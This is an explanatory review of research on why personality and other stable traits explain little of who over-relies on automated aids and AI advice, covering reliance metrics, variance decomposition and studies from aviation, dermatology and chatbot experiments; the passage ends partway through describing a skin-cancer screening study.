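# Why personality and other stable traits explain little of who over-relies on automation

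## What automation bias is and what it means for a trait to explain it

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself, which leads to errors. The aid can be an autopilot, an alarm, a program that scores job applicants or a chatbot. Researchers first studied the problem in aviation and healthcare, which have long depended on automated tools. In the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024).

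In most experiments, some people accept more of an aid's wrong advice than others do, and personality is an obvious possible explanation. Perhaps people who are trusting, or who dislike hard thinking, defer more to machines. Testing this requires a score for over-reliance and a way to estimate how much of the variation in decisions comes from differences between people.

### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

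A commission error is following wrong advice. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach set up a case of it with 260 people, who received job applicants with ready-made scores, apparently from an algorithm, and could edit them. For some participants the scores carried a racial bias. When the researchers asked outright, about 60% of these participants had not noticed it. Someone who lets an unjustly low score stand, with the applicant's file open in front of them, has made a commission error. (As a group, though, the people with biased scores did edit them more than the others edited fair ones, so the bad advice did not go through wholesale.)

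A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a doctor uses prescribing software that warns of dangerous drug combinations, but its database lacks an entry for a new drug. No warning appears, and the doctor signs a prescription that they would have questioned if they had been writing it on paper.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. For example, a pilot might fly by hand through rough weather while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. The system misses enough faults to justify a glance at the gauges every minute, but the pilot looks only every ten minutes. The pilot is complacent even if the engine runs well and the flight ends without any error. Counting errors therefore measures complacency only indirectly, because the count also depends on whether the automation failed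 while nobody was looking.

The opposite error is disuse, where a person rejects an aid that would have improved their performance. Any score for over-reliance has to account for disuse too, because a person who ignores all advice will never follow wrong advice.

### The model of Parasuraman and Manzey

Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect novices and experts. Simple practice does not cure complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent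 it.

Their integrated model attributes both phenomena to a dynamic interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. If these causes interact, the effect of a person's inclination to leave machines alone depends on the situation and the automation, whereas if they simply added up, it would increase over-reliance by the same amount everywhere. Suppose two pilots differ in this inclination. On a calm flight, both have time to check the gauges and do so. In rough weather, only one keeps checking. If they have a monitor that fails every few minutes, both check the gauges whatever the weather. Even a questionnaire that measured the inclination perfectly would predict behaviour in only one of these three settings.

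So personality has a real role in the model, which also explains why its effects might appear in some studies and not others. The finding that both experts and novices show automation bias doesn't settle how large that role is, because the bias can occur in every group and still vary a good deal among its members.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice from AI, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A person's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it, or may trust a system highly because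 it happens to agree with them.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a scale of trust and intended belief correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. This correlation is moderate, so many people could say they trust the AI but override its advice, or say they distrust it but follow its advice. A study that finds a trait is related to trust therefore hasn't shown that the trait is related to reliance, let alone to reliance on wrong advice.

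### How researchers score reliance

The simplest score is the overreliance rate:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall verdict overrode 43.8% of the wrong verdicts. They accepted the other 56.2%, which is their overreliance rate.

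This score can count people as over-reliant even if they would have made the machine's mistake without its advice. The car buyers saw the listing and the advice together, so nobody can tell which of them would have misjudged the price unaided. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, gave an "over-reliance" score even to its control group, which saw no AI suggestions. The score was the share of questions people got wrong among those where the AI was wrong. The group that saw the suggestions scored significantly higher, and only that difference can be attributed to the advice.

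Most experiments deal with this by asking twice. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again; 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used some version of this procedure. It allows two finer scores, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced. Relative AI reliance measures how often people rightly switch to the AI, and relative self-reliance how often they rightly stay with their own answer:

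relative AI reliance = switches to right advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose one person answers 40 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right on 28 of them.

| Advice | First answer | Cases | Second answer |
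|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 18 | Keeps all 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches to the advice in 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Keeps own answer in 6, switches in 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Keeps all 4 |

Relative AI reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. Relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The overreliance rate is (2 + 4) ÷ 12, or 50%, since the person ended up with the aid's wrong answer in six cases out of twelve. But in four of those six, the person's first answer was already the same wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the first answer differed from the advice, and by that rule the same person accepted 2 wrong recommendations out of 8, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis list another formula, which divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, and gives 2 ÷ 18, or 11%. The same person's rate is therefore 50%, 25%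 or 11% depending on the formula, so anyone comparing trait studies has to check which one each study used.

The two ratios also distinguish two easily confused effects a trait could have, making people more willing to follow machines and making them better at spotting errors. The first effect alone will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, while the second should raise both. At the extremes, a person who follows all advice has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and a person who ignores all advice has the reverse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measures the ability to spot errors with a single number, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, again counting only disagreements. The person in the table scores 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 1, however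 much advice they accept.

Where the answer is a quantity, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a person guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, reads the advice "600 km" and settles on 460, the weight of advice is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.3. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who seemed good. The measure picks up small shifts that a yes-or-no question would miss, but it doesn't show whether the shift was wise. Moving 30% of the way towards a terrible estimate gives the same 0.3 as moving 30% of the way towards a good one, so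 the weight of advice measures over-reliance only when the researcher knows that the advice was bad.

### Traits and states

A trait is a characteristic of a person that is stable over months and across situations. The best-known set is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Work on automation often adds need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy and seek effortful thinking, and propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust technology before knowing a given system. One would expect people high in propensity to trust to follow more advice of every kind, and people high in need for cognition to check more and so to sort good advice from bad. Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires and look for an association with reliance. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), for instance, tested whether the Big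 Five were associated with people's readiness to change their answers after AI advice, and reported a negative coefficient for openness.

A state is a condition of the moment, such as current trust, effort or fatigue. The same word can name a state or a trait. "Trusting" may describe someone's character or how they feel about a particular program after its last three answers. Researchers can separate the two, at least roughly, by measuring people repeatedly and splitting each rating into the person's average and that occasion's deviation from it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) did this for AI-mediated financial advice and found that trust was the strongest correlate of reliance within the same person, with a coefficient of 0.533. When someone's trust rose above their usual level, so did their reliance. A stable trait cannot produce that pattern directly, because it does not change from one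 message to the next.

A person's average over one session reflects character, but also things like a bad night's sleep or a poor first impression of the program. To call the average a trait, researchers would have to test the person again months later and get a similar result.

### What it means to explain variance

Researchers usually report the link between a trait and reliance as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. With a single predictor, squaring r gives the explained variance, which is the share of the differences in the outcome that the predictor accounts for. A trait that has a correlation of 0.2 with reliance accounts for 0.04, or 4%, of the differences in reliance.

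A trait that correlates with reliance at r = 0.2 explains 4% of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Without the squaring, predicting each person's reliance from the trait makes the typical error about 2% smaller than guessing the average for everybody (the square root of 0.96 is 0.98). If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 56% of people in the upper half on the trait will also be in the upper half on reliance, compared with 50% by chance. That difference could matter to an organisation with a hundred thousand users, but it is of little use for deciding which of two employees should supervise the machine.

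The correlation of 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a useful point of comparison. Squared, it comes to 18%. Those participants were answering questions about the very system whose advice they were getting, and their answers still left more than four fifths of the differences in behaviour unaccounted for. A questionnaire about character in general starts much further from the decision. ("Accounts for" is also a statistical phrase here. It does not establish that the predictor is a cause.)

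### How much of a decision belongs to the person

There is a limit on what a trait can explain, and it comes from the outcome rather than from the questionnaire. Imagine many people who each make decisions in many situations, some of them more than once. One can write each outcome as a sum:

outcome = overall mean + person + situation + person-by-situation + residual

The person part is how far someone departs from the average everywhere. The situation part is how far a case or a setting pushes everyone the same way, as a persuasive but wrong recommendation would. The person-by-situation part covers people who react differently to the same thing: one defers to the machine on medical questions only, another only when tired of the task. The residual is whatever is left, including slips and luck. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total:

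total variance = person + situation + person-by-situation + residual

In an invented example, stable differences between people account for 15% of the variance in single decisions, the situation for 35%, the person-by-situation interaction for 20% and the residual for 30%. A stable trait has one value per person, so it cannot explain why the same person accepted the fourth recommendation and rejected the fifth. Its direct effect can therefore explain at most the 15%. Even a perfect measure of everything stable in people would correlate with single decisions at no more than 0.39, the square root of 0.15. A real trait captures only some of these stable differences. If it correlates at 0.5 with the person component, it explains a quarter of the 15%, or just under 4% of the total variance.

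The ceiling rises if the researcher models interactions between traits and situations. For example, an analysis that lets the effect of propensity to trust vary with workload can also explain some of the 20%, which raises the theoretical limit to 35%. Under Parasuraman and Manzey's model, these interactions are the place to look. But the researcher must name the right situation in advance and measure behaviour in it, which a study with a single task in a single setting cannot do. Separating the interaction from the residual also requires observing the same person in the same kind of situation repeatedly.

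How much a trait explains also depends on whether a study looks at people's averages or at single decisions. Many trait studies compare people's average reliance over a whole session, and averaging removes much of the variance that comes from single cases. In the invented example, the trait accounts for 25% of the differences between people's long-run averages but less than 4% of the differences between single decisions. It therefore predicts who over-relies in general better than it predicts whether a particular person will accept a particular piece of wrong advice.

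The share of variance that lies between people differs widely across studies. In *Ready for What?* (2026), 982 people gave 15,200 ratings of readiness for challenges that AI and robotics raise. The variance between people was 0.442 and the remaining variance was 0.919, so differences between people accounted for 32.5% of the total (0.442 ÷ 1.361). These ratings were opinions, however, and a habit of ticking high or low boxes on a rating scale counts as a stable difference between people.

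In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues estimated how much decisions varied between listings and between people. Each of the 240 participants judged 16 listings, and the outcome was whether the final judgement was correct. On the log-odds scale of their model, the standard deviation was 0.929 between listings and 0.0004, practically zero, between people. The raw scores fit this result. If every participant had a 64% chance of judging each car correctly, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and the actual figure was 11.5. Some people did score much better than others, but no more so than if all 240 had been equally good at the task, so there were no differences in ability on that outcome for a personality questionnaire to explain.

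Accuracy is an imprecise measure of over-reliance, though. If an aid is right 75% of the time, a person who accepts both its right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often gains 7.5 points of accuracy from the cases where it is right and loses 2.5 from those where it is wrong, a net gain of only 5 points. Participants may therefore have differed more in how readily they followed the AI than in how accurate they were.

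## What studies found when they tested traits

Studies of personality and automation measure different outcomes, and a trait that predicts one may not predict another. Most ask people how much they trust a system. Others measure how well people perform with automation, whether they choose to use it, or how often they follow its advice. Only a few count how often people follow wrong advice, the outcome that matters most for automation bias.

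### Performance with automation

More and more US Air Force jobs involve supervising automated systems, so the service wants to know which recruits will do this well. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, reviewed the existing experiments for the Air Force and found that most were small and their results varied. They therefore carried out a meta-analysis, averaging the correlations from different studies and giving larger samples more weight.

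Abilities predicted performance much better than personality did. Spatial ability correlated with performance at 0.52 (27% of the variance) and working memory at 0.43 (18%). Among the Big Five traits, conscientiousness had the strongest correlation at 0.26 (7%), followed by neuroticism at −0.17 (3%) and agreeableness at 0.15 (2%). The correlations for extraversion and openness were close to zero.

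The averages for personality are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness runs from 0.08 to 0.42, so the trait could explain anywhere from less than 1% to nearly 18% of the variance. The interval for extraversion runs from −0.44 to 0.36, so the effect could be substantial in either direction. Intervals this wide can arise when a trait helps in some tasks and hurts in others. Brady and colleagues suspected such moderators (variables that change the strength or direction of a relationship) but had too few studies to test for them.

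Their results for two related kinds of task support the suspicion. Conscientious people did better at monitoring, which involves watching for occasional events (a correlation of 0.19), but slightly worse at multitasking (−0.07), where every study found a negative correlation. Attention to detail may help people watch a single display but slow them down when they have several things to do. Neuroticism was more consistent, with correlations of −0.15 for monitoring and −0.16 for multitasking, almost the same as for performance with automation.

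None of these figures measures over-reliance. If an aid is right 95% of the time and the operator is very busy, an operator who rechecks its work is less complacent than one who accepts everything, but performs worse because the checking takes time from other tasks. Brady and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lin that found a similar pattern. Under high workload, conscientiousness was the only Big Five trait associated with less reliance on the automation, and the conscientious participants were less accurate and missed more tasks. The positive average for conscientiousness therefore doesn't show whether conscientious people over-rely more or less. The meta-analysis could not estimate any correlation between traits and complacency because there were too few comparable studies.

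Szalma and Taylor (2011), in *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, found that the effects of traits depend on the task. They asked 161 students to spot threats on either two or four displays while operating a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. An automated aid gave advice that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The demands of the task had the strongest influence on the results, and at least one feature of the task generally changed how a trait related to an outcome. Neuroticism, for example, went with poorer performance only in some conditions. Extraversion and agreeableness each went with more worry or frustration in one condition and less in another.

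Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts this kind of interaction, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. Five traits, several measures of stress and workload, and several task conditions allow a great many possible interactions, and some will look real by chance. The outcomes were also performance, workload, stress and coping, so the study shows that personality affects how people experience automation, but not who makes errors by following it.

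### Trust ratings

Personality is more clearly related to what people say about a system. In the Air Force meta-analysis, agreeable and conscientious people reported moderately higher trust in automation. The link with neuroticism was weaker than many would expect. For these estimates, Brady and colleagues used only studies in which people rated their own trust, not those that inferred it from behaviour.

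They also looked at a narrower characteristic, the "perfect automation schema", which is a set of beliefs about how automated systems work. One part of it is high expectations, as in the belief that automated systems perform perfectly. The other is all-or-none thinking, the view that a system which makes one error is broken. High expectations had a moderate correlation with trust, and all-or-none thinking had almost none. (The same authors carried out all the studies behind these two estimates, which could bias them.)

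However, a near-zero average can hide two opposite effects. According to Brady and colleagues, a 2015 study by Merritt and others found that all-or-none thinkers trusted a system more at first and lost more trust once it made errors. A researcher who measured trust before the first error would find a positive correlation between trust and all-or-none thinking. After several errors, that correlation might vanish or reverse, even if nobody's general beliefs about automation had changed.

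### The Big Five and following advice

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured trust and behaviour in the same people, so we can see whether a trait affects both alike. The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, and the participants decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 166 (57%) now rejected it. Only 11 of the 116 who had rejected it now approved it.

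The researchers measured each Big Five trait with two questions. They report standardised coefficients, which give the expected change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when a trait rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. More conscientious people trusted the assistant more, both in feeling comfortable about relying on it (0.21) and in considering it honest and unbiased (0.19), but they were not detectably more likely to follow it (0.03).

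Agreeable people also trusted the assistant more (0.12 and 0.14), and yet they followed it less (−0.14). Part of this negative effect disappears when one counts the route through trust. Agreeableness raised both kinds of trust, and trust in turn raised reliance:

effect through trust = 0.12 × 0.11 + 0.14 × 0.21 ≈ 0.04

net effect = −0.14 + 0.04 = −0.10

The second number in each product is the coefficient from that kind of trust to reliance. Someone with a 57% chance of switching to the assistant's side would have roughly a 52% chance if they were one standard deviation more agreeable.

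Yazan and colleagues suggest this happened because agreeable people held on to the experts' opinion. The experts and the AI disagreed, so deferring to one meant resisting the other. If this explanation is right, the same trait could make people follow an AI more when no expert contradicts it, and a study without experts could find the opposite effect. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every participant saw the experts' assessment first.

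The result could also be luck. Its p-value was 0.032, so a coefficient at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if agreeableness had no effect. But the researchers tested five traits. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The coefficients for the other three traits ranged from −0.11 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant. None of the five traits predicted how far people's confidence in the experts fell.

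The study is also limited as evidence about automation bias, because the dispute between the experts and the assistant had no correct answer. A participant who changed sides had relied on the AI but had not necessarily made an error.

### Need for cognition

If people high in need for cognition check more, they should accept fewer wrong answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments that support this. Participants who worked without help were right about 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71% when a chatbot gave the correct answer and fell to about 31% when it gave a wrong one. Participants high in need for cognition recognised and rejected the wrong answers more often. Unlike most trait studies, these experiments measured whether people accepted wrong advice.

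In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Suppose they were split into two equal halves by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, and both halves consulted the chatbot equally often. Even if the lower half followed every wrong answer, the upper half would still have followed about 60% of the wrong answers they saw.

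Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found no significant effect of need for cognition on a different outcome, how often people used a chatbot for simple tasks. They gave 498 Americans four tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with a chatbot available beside the answer box. People used it on 47% of the tasks, although it didn't save them a significant amount of time. The researchers had predicted that people who like thinking would use it less, and the coefficient had the expected sign, but it was small and far from significant (−0.07, p = 0.50).

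The two findings are compatible because using a chatbot is different from believing it. A person who likes thinking may consult the chatbot as often as anyone else but read its answers more critically. Yu and colleagues counted some participants as users even though they used the chatbot only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

In the same research, Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to estimate how long the tasks would take them alone and with help, either from an AI or from another person. People with a low need for cognition, meaning those who disliked thinking, expected the help to save more time. In the other sample, however, the trait had no detectable association with the decision to use help.

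How a study scores errors can also create or hide an effect of need for cognition. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and the AI recommends a wrong one. A careless participant who ignores the AI and guesses will probably pick a different wrong answer. In the overreliance rate, this counts as resisting the advice because the answer differs from the AI's. If people low in need for cognition guess more, they can have a lower overreliance rate than careful people who considered the advice and found it plausible. Researchers can detect this by separately reporting how often participants chose the correct answer, the AI's wrong answer and any other wrong answer.

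### General trust in technology and attitudes to AI

Propensity to trust technology bears more directly on the decision to rely on automation than the Big Five traits do. In the experiments PsyPost describes, people with higher general trust in technology were more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

For several related measures, the evidence is about use rather than over-reliance. Yu and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I believe that AI will improve my work" and "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". People with more favourable attitudes used the chatbot more (coefficient 0.26, p < 0.001). One of the statements, "I think I will use AI technology in the future", nearly restates the outcome, but the result doesn't depend on it, because each of the four predicted use when tested separately.

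These attitudes may not be traits. Participants rated the statements after the tasks, so someone who had just found the chatbot helpful may have rated AI more favourably for that reason. To show that a stable attitude drives use, researchers would need to measure it well before the session.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who reported more familiarity with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" considered the assistant less honest and unbiased (−0.14) but followed it more (0.18). More agreeable people showed the reverse pattern, trusting the assistant more but relying on it less. The researchers suggest that people who feel knowledgeable may overrate their ability to judge the advice, or may use it strategically without thinking highly of it, but they tested neither explanation.

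Researchers have also considered traits that describe how people relate to each other. In *Who Listens to AI?*, Shu, Jia and He (2026) suggest that people with high attachment anxiety, who worry about rejection by those close to them, may irrationally overvalue algorithms and could therefore adopt wrong suggestions.

### Asking for advice and following it

A person using a chatbot first decides whether to ask it for help, then what to do with the answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured these two decisions separately. They asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could request an AI-written plan for each event. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 by how similar the submitted plan was to the AI's text.

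Participants requested advice for 81% of the events, and more than half of the plans they then submitted had a similarity above 0.8. At the end they answered questions about their own abilities, their views of AI and their habits. Two of the answers independently predicted requests. For each extra point participants gave their own planning ability on a seven-point scale, their request rate was about 5 percentage points lower. For each extra point they gave the AI for how much it had helped in the experiment, the rate was about 9 percentage points higher. The second result is partly circular, because a person who never requested a plan had little reason to call the AI helpful.

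Neither these beliefs nor age, gender, education or employment had a clear relationship with how closely people followed the advice once they had it. The only exception was that people who used generative AI more often in daily life stayed closer to its text, with a correlation of 0.16, or under 3% of the variance. This result is uncertain because the p-value was 0.033 and Colombatto and colleagues examined many characteristics. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found no significant link between frequency of use and reliance, and their coefficient was negative (−0.09).

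Participants' confidence before each event did predict how closely they followed the AI. They rated how confident they were in themselves and in the AI for that event, and they kept closer to the AI's text when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves.

Colombatto and colleagues also tested for omission errors, which few studies in this literature do. They removed a key step from each of the AI's plans. About 30% of the plans by people who declined the advice included the missing step, compared with 15% of the plans by people who requested it. The people who requested advice may have been worse planners, so in a second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. They removed more steps this time, and people without advice included 25% of them, compared with 18% for people with advice, so the advice itself caused some of the omissions.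 In both experiments, people's confidence in the AI beforehand did not predict whether they would include the missing steps. The researchers did not test whether stable traits predicted this.

People clearly differed in their readiness to turn to AI, although need for cognition did not predict which people were more ready to do so. If each of the 200 participants had had the same 81% chance of requesting advice each time, about 86 would have requested it for all four events (0.81⁴ = 0.43), and fewer than one would never have requested it. In fact, 126 always requested it and 16 never did. The same calculation for Yu and colleagues' simple tasks gives about 5% who always use the chatbot and 8% who never do, but 17.5% always used it and 20.7% never did.

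Some of that consistency may have come from the session itself. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people use AI for two tasks and others work alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. A person who happens to use AI on the first task may therefore keep using it and appear to have a strong disposition to do so.

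### The findings side by side

In the table, the trust and advice figures for the Big Five are standardised coefficients from Yazan and colleagues. The first is for comfort in relying on the assistant, and the second is for belief in its honesty. The performance figures are correlations from Brady and colleagues. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. The coefficients from Yu and colleagues are on a different scale, so only their direction and significance can be compared with the rest.

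| Trait or measure | Trust in the system | Performance or use | Following advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.12\*, 0.14\* | Performance 0.15\* | −0.14\* |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21\*, 0.19\* | Performance 0.26\*; multitasking −0.07\* | 0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.01, 0.03 | Performance −0.17\*; multitasking −0.16\* | −0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.00, −0.09 | Performance near zero | −0.08 |
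| Openness | −0.05, 0.03 | Performance near zero | 0.04 |
| Need for cognition | – | Use −0.07 (Yu and colleagues) | Less wrong advice followed (PsyPost) |
| General trust in technology | – | – | More wrong advice followed (PsyPost) |
| Attitudes to AI | – | Use 0.26\* (Yu and colleagues) | No clear link (Colombatto and colleagues) |
| Familiarity with AI terms | −0.09, −0.14\* | – | 0.18\* (Yazan and colleagues) |
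| Frequency of AI use | 0.25\*, 0.24\* | Requests 0.06 (Colombatto and colleagues) | 0.16\* (Colombatto and colleagues); −0.09 (Yazan and colleagues) |

Three findings recur. Agreeable and conscientious people report more trust, both in the Air Force meta-analysis and in the flood-barrier experiment. More neurotic people perform slightly worse on several kinds of task. People who think well of AI choose to use it more. These findings concern trust, performance and use, not whether people follow wrong advice.

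The results for following advice are less consistent. The coefficient for agreeableness has opposite signs for trust and behaviour, and the one for frequency of use is positive in one experiment and negative in another. Openness had a negative coefficient in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* and one near zero in the flood-barrier experiment. The findings on need for cognition and general trust in technology, both about advice known to be wrong, are in the expected direction but come from a single set of experiments. The largest Big Five coefficient for following advice is −0.14, for agreeableness, which would explain about 2% of the variance if treated as a correlation.

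## From a stable trait to momentary trust to a decision

Most trait studies assume, openly or not, that personality affects reliance in two steps. First, a trait such as propensity to trust makes a person trust a particular system more than someone else would. That trust then makes them accept more of the system's advice, whether right or wrong. But a trait can clearly affect trust and have almost no effect on reliance. In the flood-barrier experiment, more conscientious participants trusted the assistant more but did not follow it more.

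### Why effects shrink along the chain

If a trait affects reliance only through trust, and no other cause links the trait to reliance, the correlations multiply:

r(trait, reliance) = r(trait, trust) × r(trust, reliance)

Suppose propensity to trust correlates with trust in a system at 0.30, and trust correlates with reliance at 0.24. If the trait affects reliance only through trust, it correlates with reliance at 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.07, which is 0.5% of the variance. Each link is stronger by itself, since the trait explains 9% of the variance in trust and trust explains nearly 6% of the variance in reliance. But no correlation can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the weaker link. Even a questionnaire that predicted trust perfectly would correlate with reliance at only 0.24.

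These numbers are realistic, though perhaps a little high. The 0.24 comes from an experiment with dermatologists, described below. The 0.30 is higher than any Big Five coefficient for trust in the flood-barrier experiment, where the largest was 0.21.

The formula fails if the trait also affects reliance by another route. A careful person might check every answer, however much they trust the system. This direct effect can add to the effect through trust or work against it, as it seemed to for agreeableness in the flood-barrier experiment. Researchers separate the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a trait's effect passes through trust (the indirect effect) and how much does not (the direct effect).

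### The chain in 223 dermatologists

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole chain from trait to trust to decision on 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. Each doctor rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could move the slider. The doctors knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not which answers were wrong. The researchers had made it misclassify five randomly chosen lesions.

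The doctors also filled in questionnaires on four traits: propensity to trust technology, need for cognition, affinity for technology (a liking for exploring technical systems) and control beliefs (the sense that one can master technology). After the task they rated their trust in the AI.

On the whole, the doctors relied on the AI very little. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 86% of the time. Doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in 82 of 5,352 decisions, or about once for every three doctors. So there were few of these commission errors for a trait to explain, and too few per doctor to measure each doctor's tendency to make them well.

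Of the four traits, only propensity to trust had a detectable effect, and that effect passed entirely through trust. The indirect effect on the weight of advice was 0.024 for each point on the five-point trait scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.042. If a doctor's first answer was 20 and the AI's was 80, one extra point of propensity to trust would move the final answer by about 1.4 points on the slider. Going from the lowest possible trait score to the highest would move it by about 6 points.

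The same trait raised relative AI reliance by 0.025 and lowered relative self-reliance by 0.030 through its effect on trust. This pattern suggests that people with more of the trait are more willing to follow advice of every kind, rather than worse at spotting errors.

Need for cognition, affinity for technology and control beliefs had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. Küper and colleagues suggest that need for cognition may not have mattered because the AI gave only a verdict, with no explanation to think about. Affinity for technology and control beliefs did seem to matter in an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which lay people assigned artworks to periods. The dermatologists may have differed because they could draw on their medical knowledge instead of their general feelings about technology. Those with more years of practice trusted and followed the AI less.

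Two features of the study weaken the case for a causal chain. The researchers had planned to test all the characteristics together in one model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analysed each one separately. Some of the apparent effect of propensity to trust could therefore be due to a correlated characteristic. The doctors also rated their trust after making their decisions. Following the AI many times may have led some of them to report more trust, so part of the link between trust and reliance may reflect the effect of reliance on trust.

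### How much trust explained

In the same study, trust explained 5.8% of the variance in the weight of advice. For the two ratios, the paper gives much higher figures: 24.1% for relative AI reliance and 21% for relative self-reliance. These don't fit the F values printed next to them. (F is a test statistic that compares the variation a model explains with the variation it leaves unexplained.) With a single predictor, the explained variance follows directly from F:

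explained variance = F ÷ (F + residual degrees of freedom)

The residual degrees of freedom are the number of people minus two, or 221, though the paper prints 222. Using the printed number gives:

| Outcome | F | Calculation | Explained variance | Printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 13.6 | 13.6 ÷ 235.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 13.9 | 13.9 ÷ 235.9 | 5.9% | 24.1% |
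| Relative self-reliance | 10.2 | 10.2 ÷ 232.2 | 4.4% | 21% |

The two high figures are probably unsquared correlations, since the square root of 0.059 is 0.24 and the square root of 0.044 is 0.21. The paper's discussion repeats the 24.1%, so a reader could easily conclude that trust explained about four times as much variance as it did.

### Trust and reliance across people

The second link is also weak among people other than dermatologists. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it (their term for reliance). Across about a dozen articles, the weighted mean correlation across people is around 0.15, or 2% of the variance, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Individual results range from −0.23 to 0.71, but those two extremes come from experiments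 with 18 and 6 people.

Trust seems to relate more closely to monitoring. In the few small studies that recorded how much people looked at the automation, the mean correlation between trust and looking was about −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. Trust may therefore predict complacency better than it predicts whether someone accepts a given piece of advice.

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied the automation's accuracy. Higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. So even when people's trust does change, their behaviour changes less.

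*Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019) tested both links with 244 university students, who screened 100 images for skin cancer. For each image, they either judged it themselves or let an automated system decide, without seeing the system's answer first. The system was right 60% of the time, roughly as often as untrained people, so neither choice was obviously better. Participants saw the correct answer after every image.

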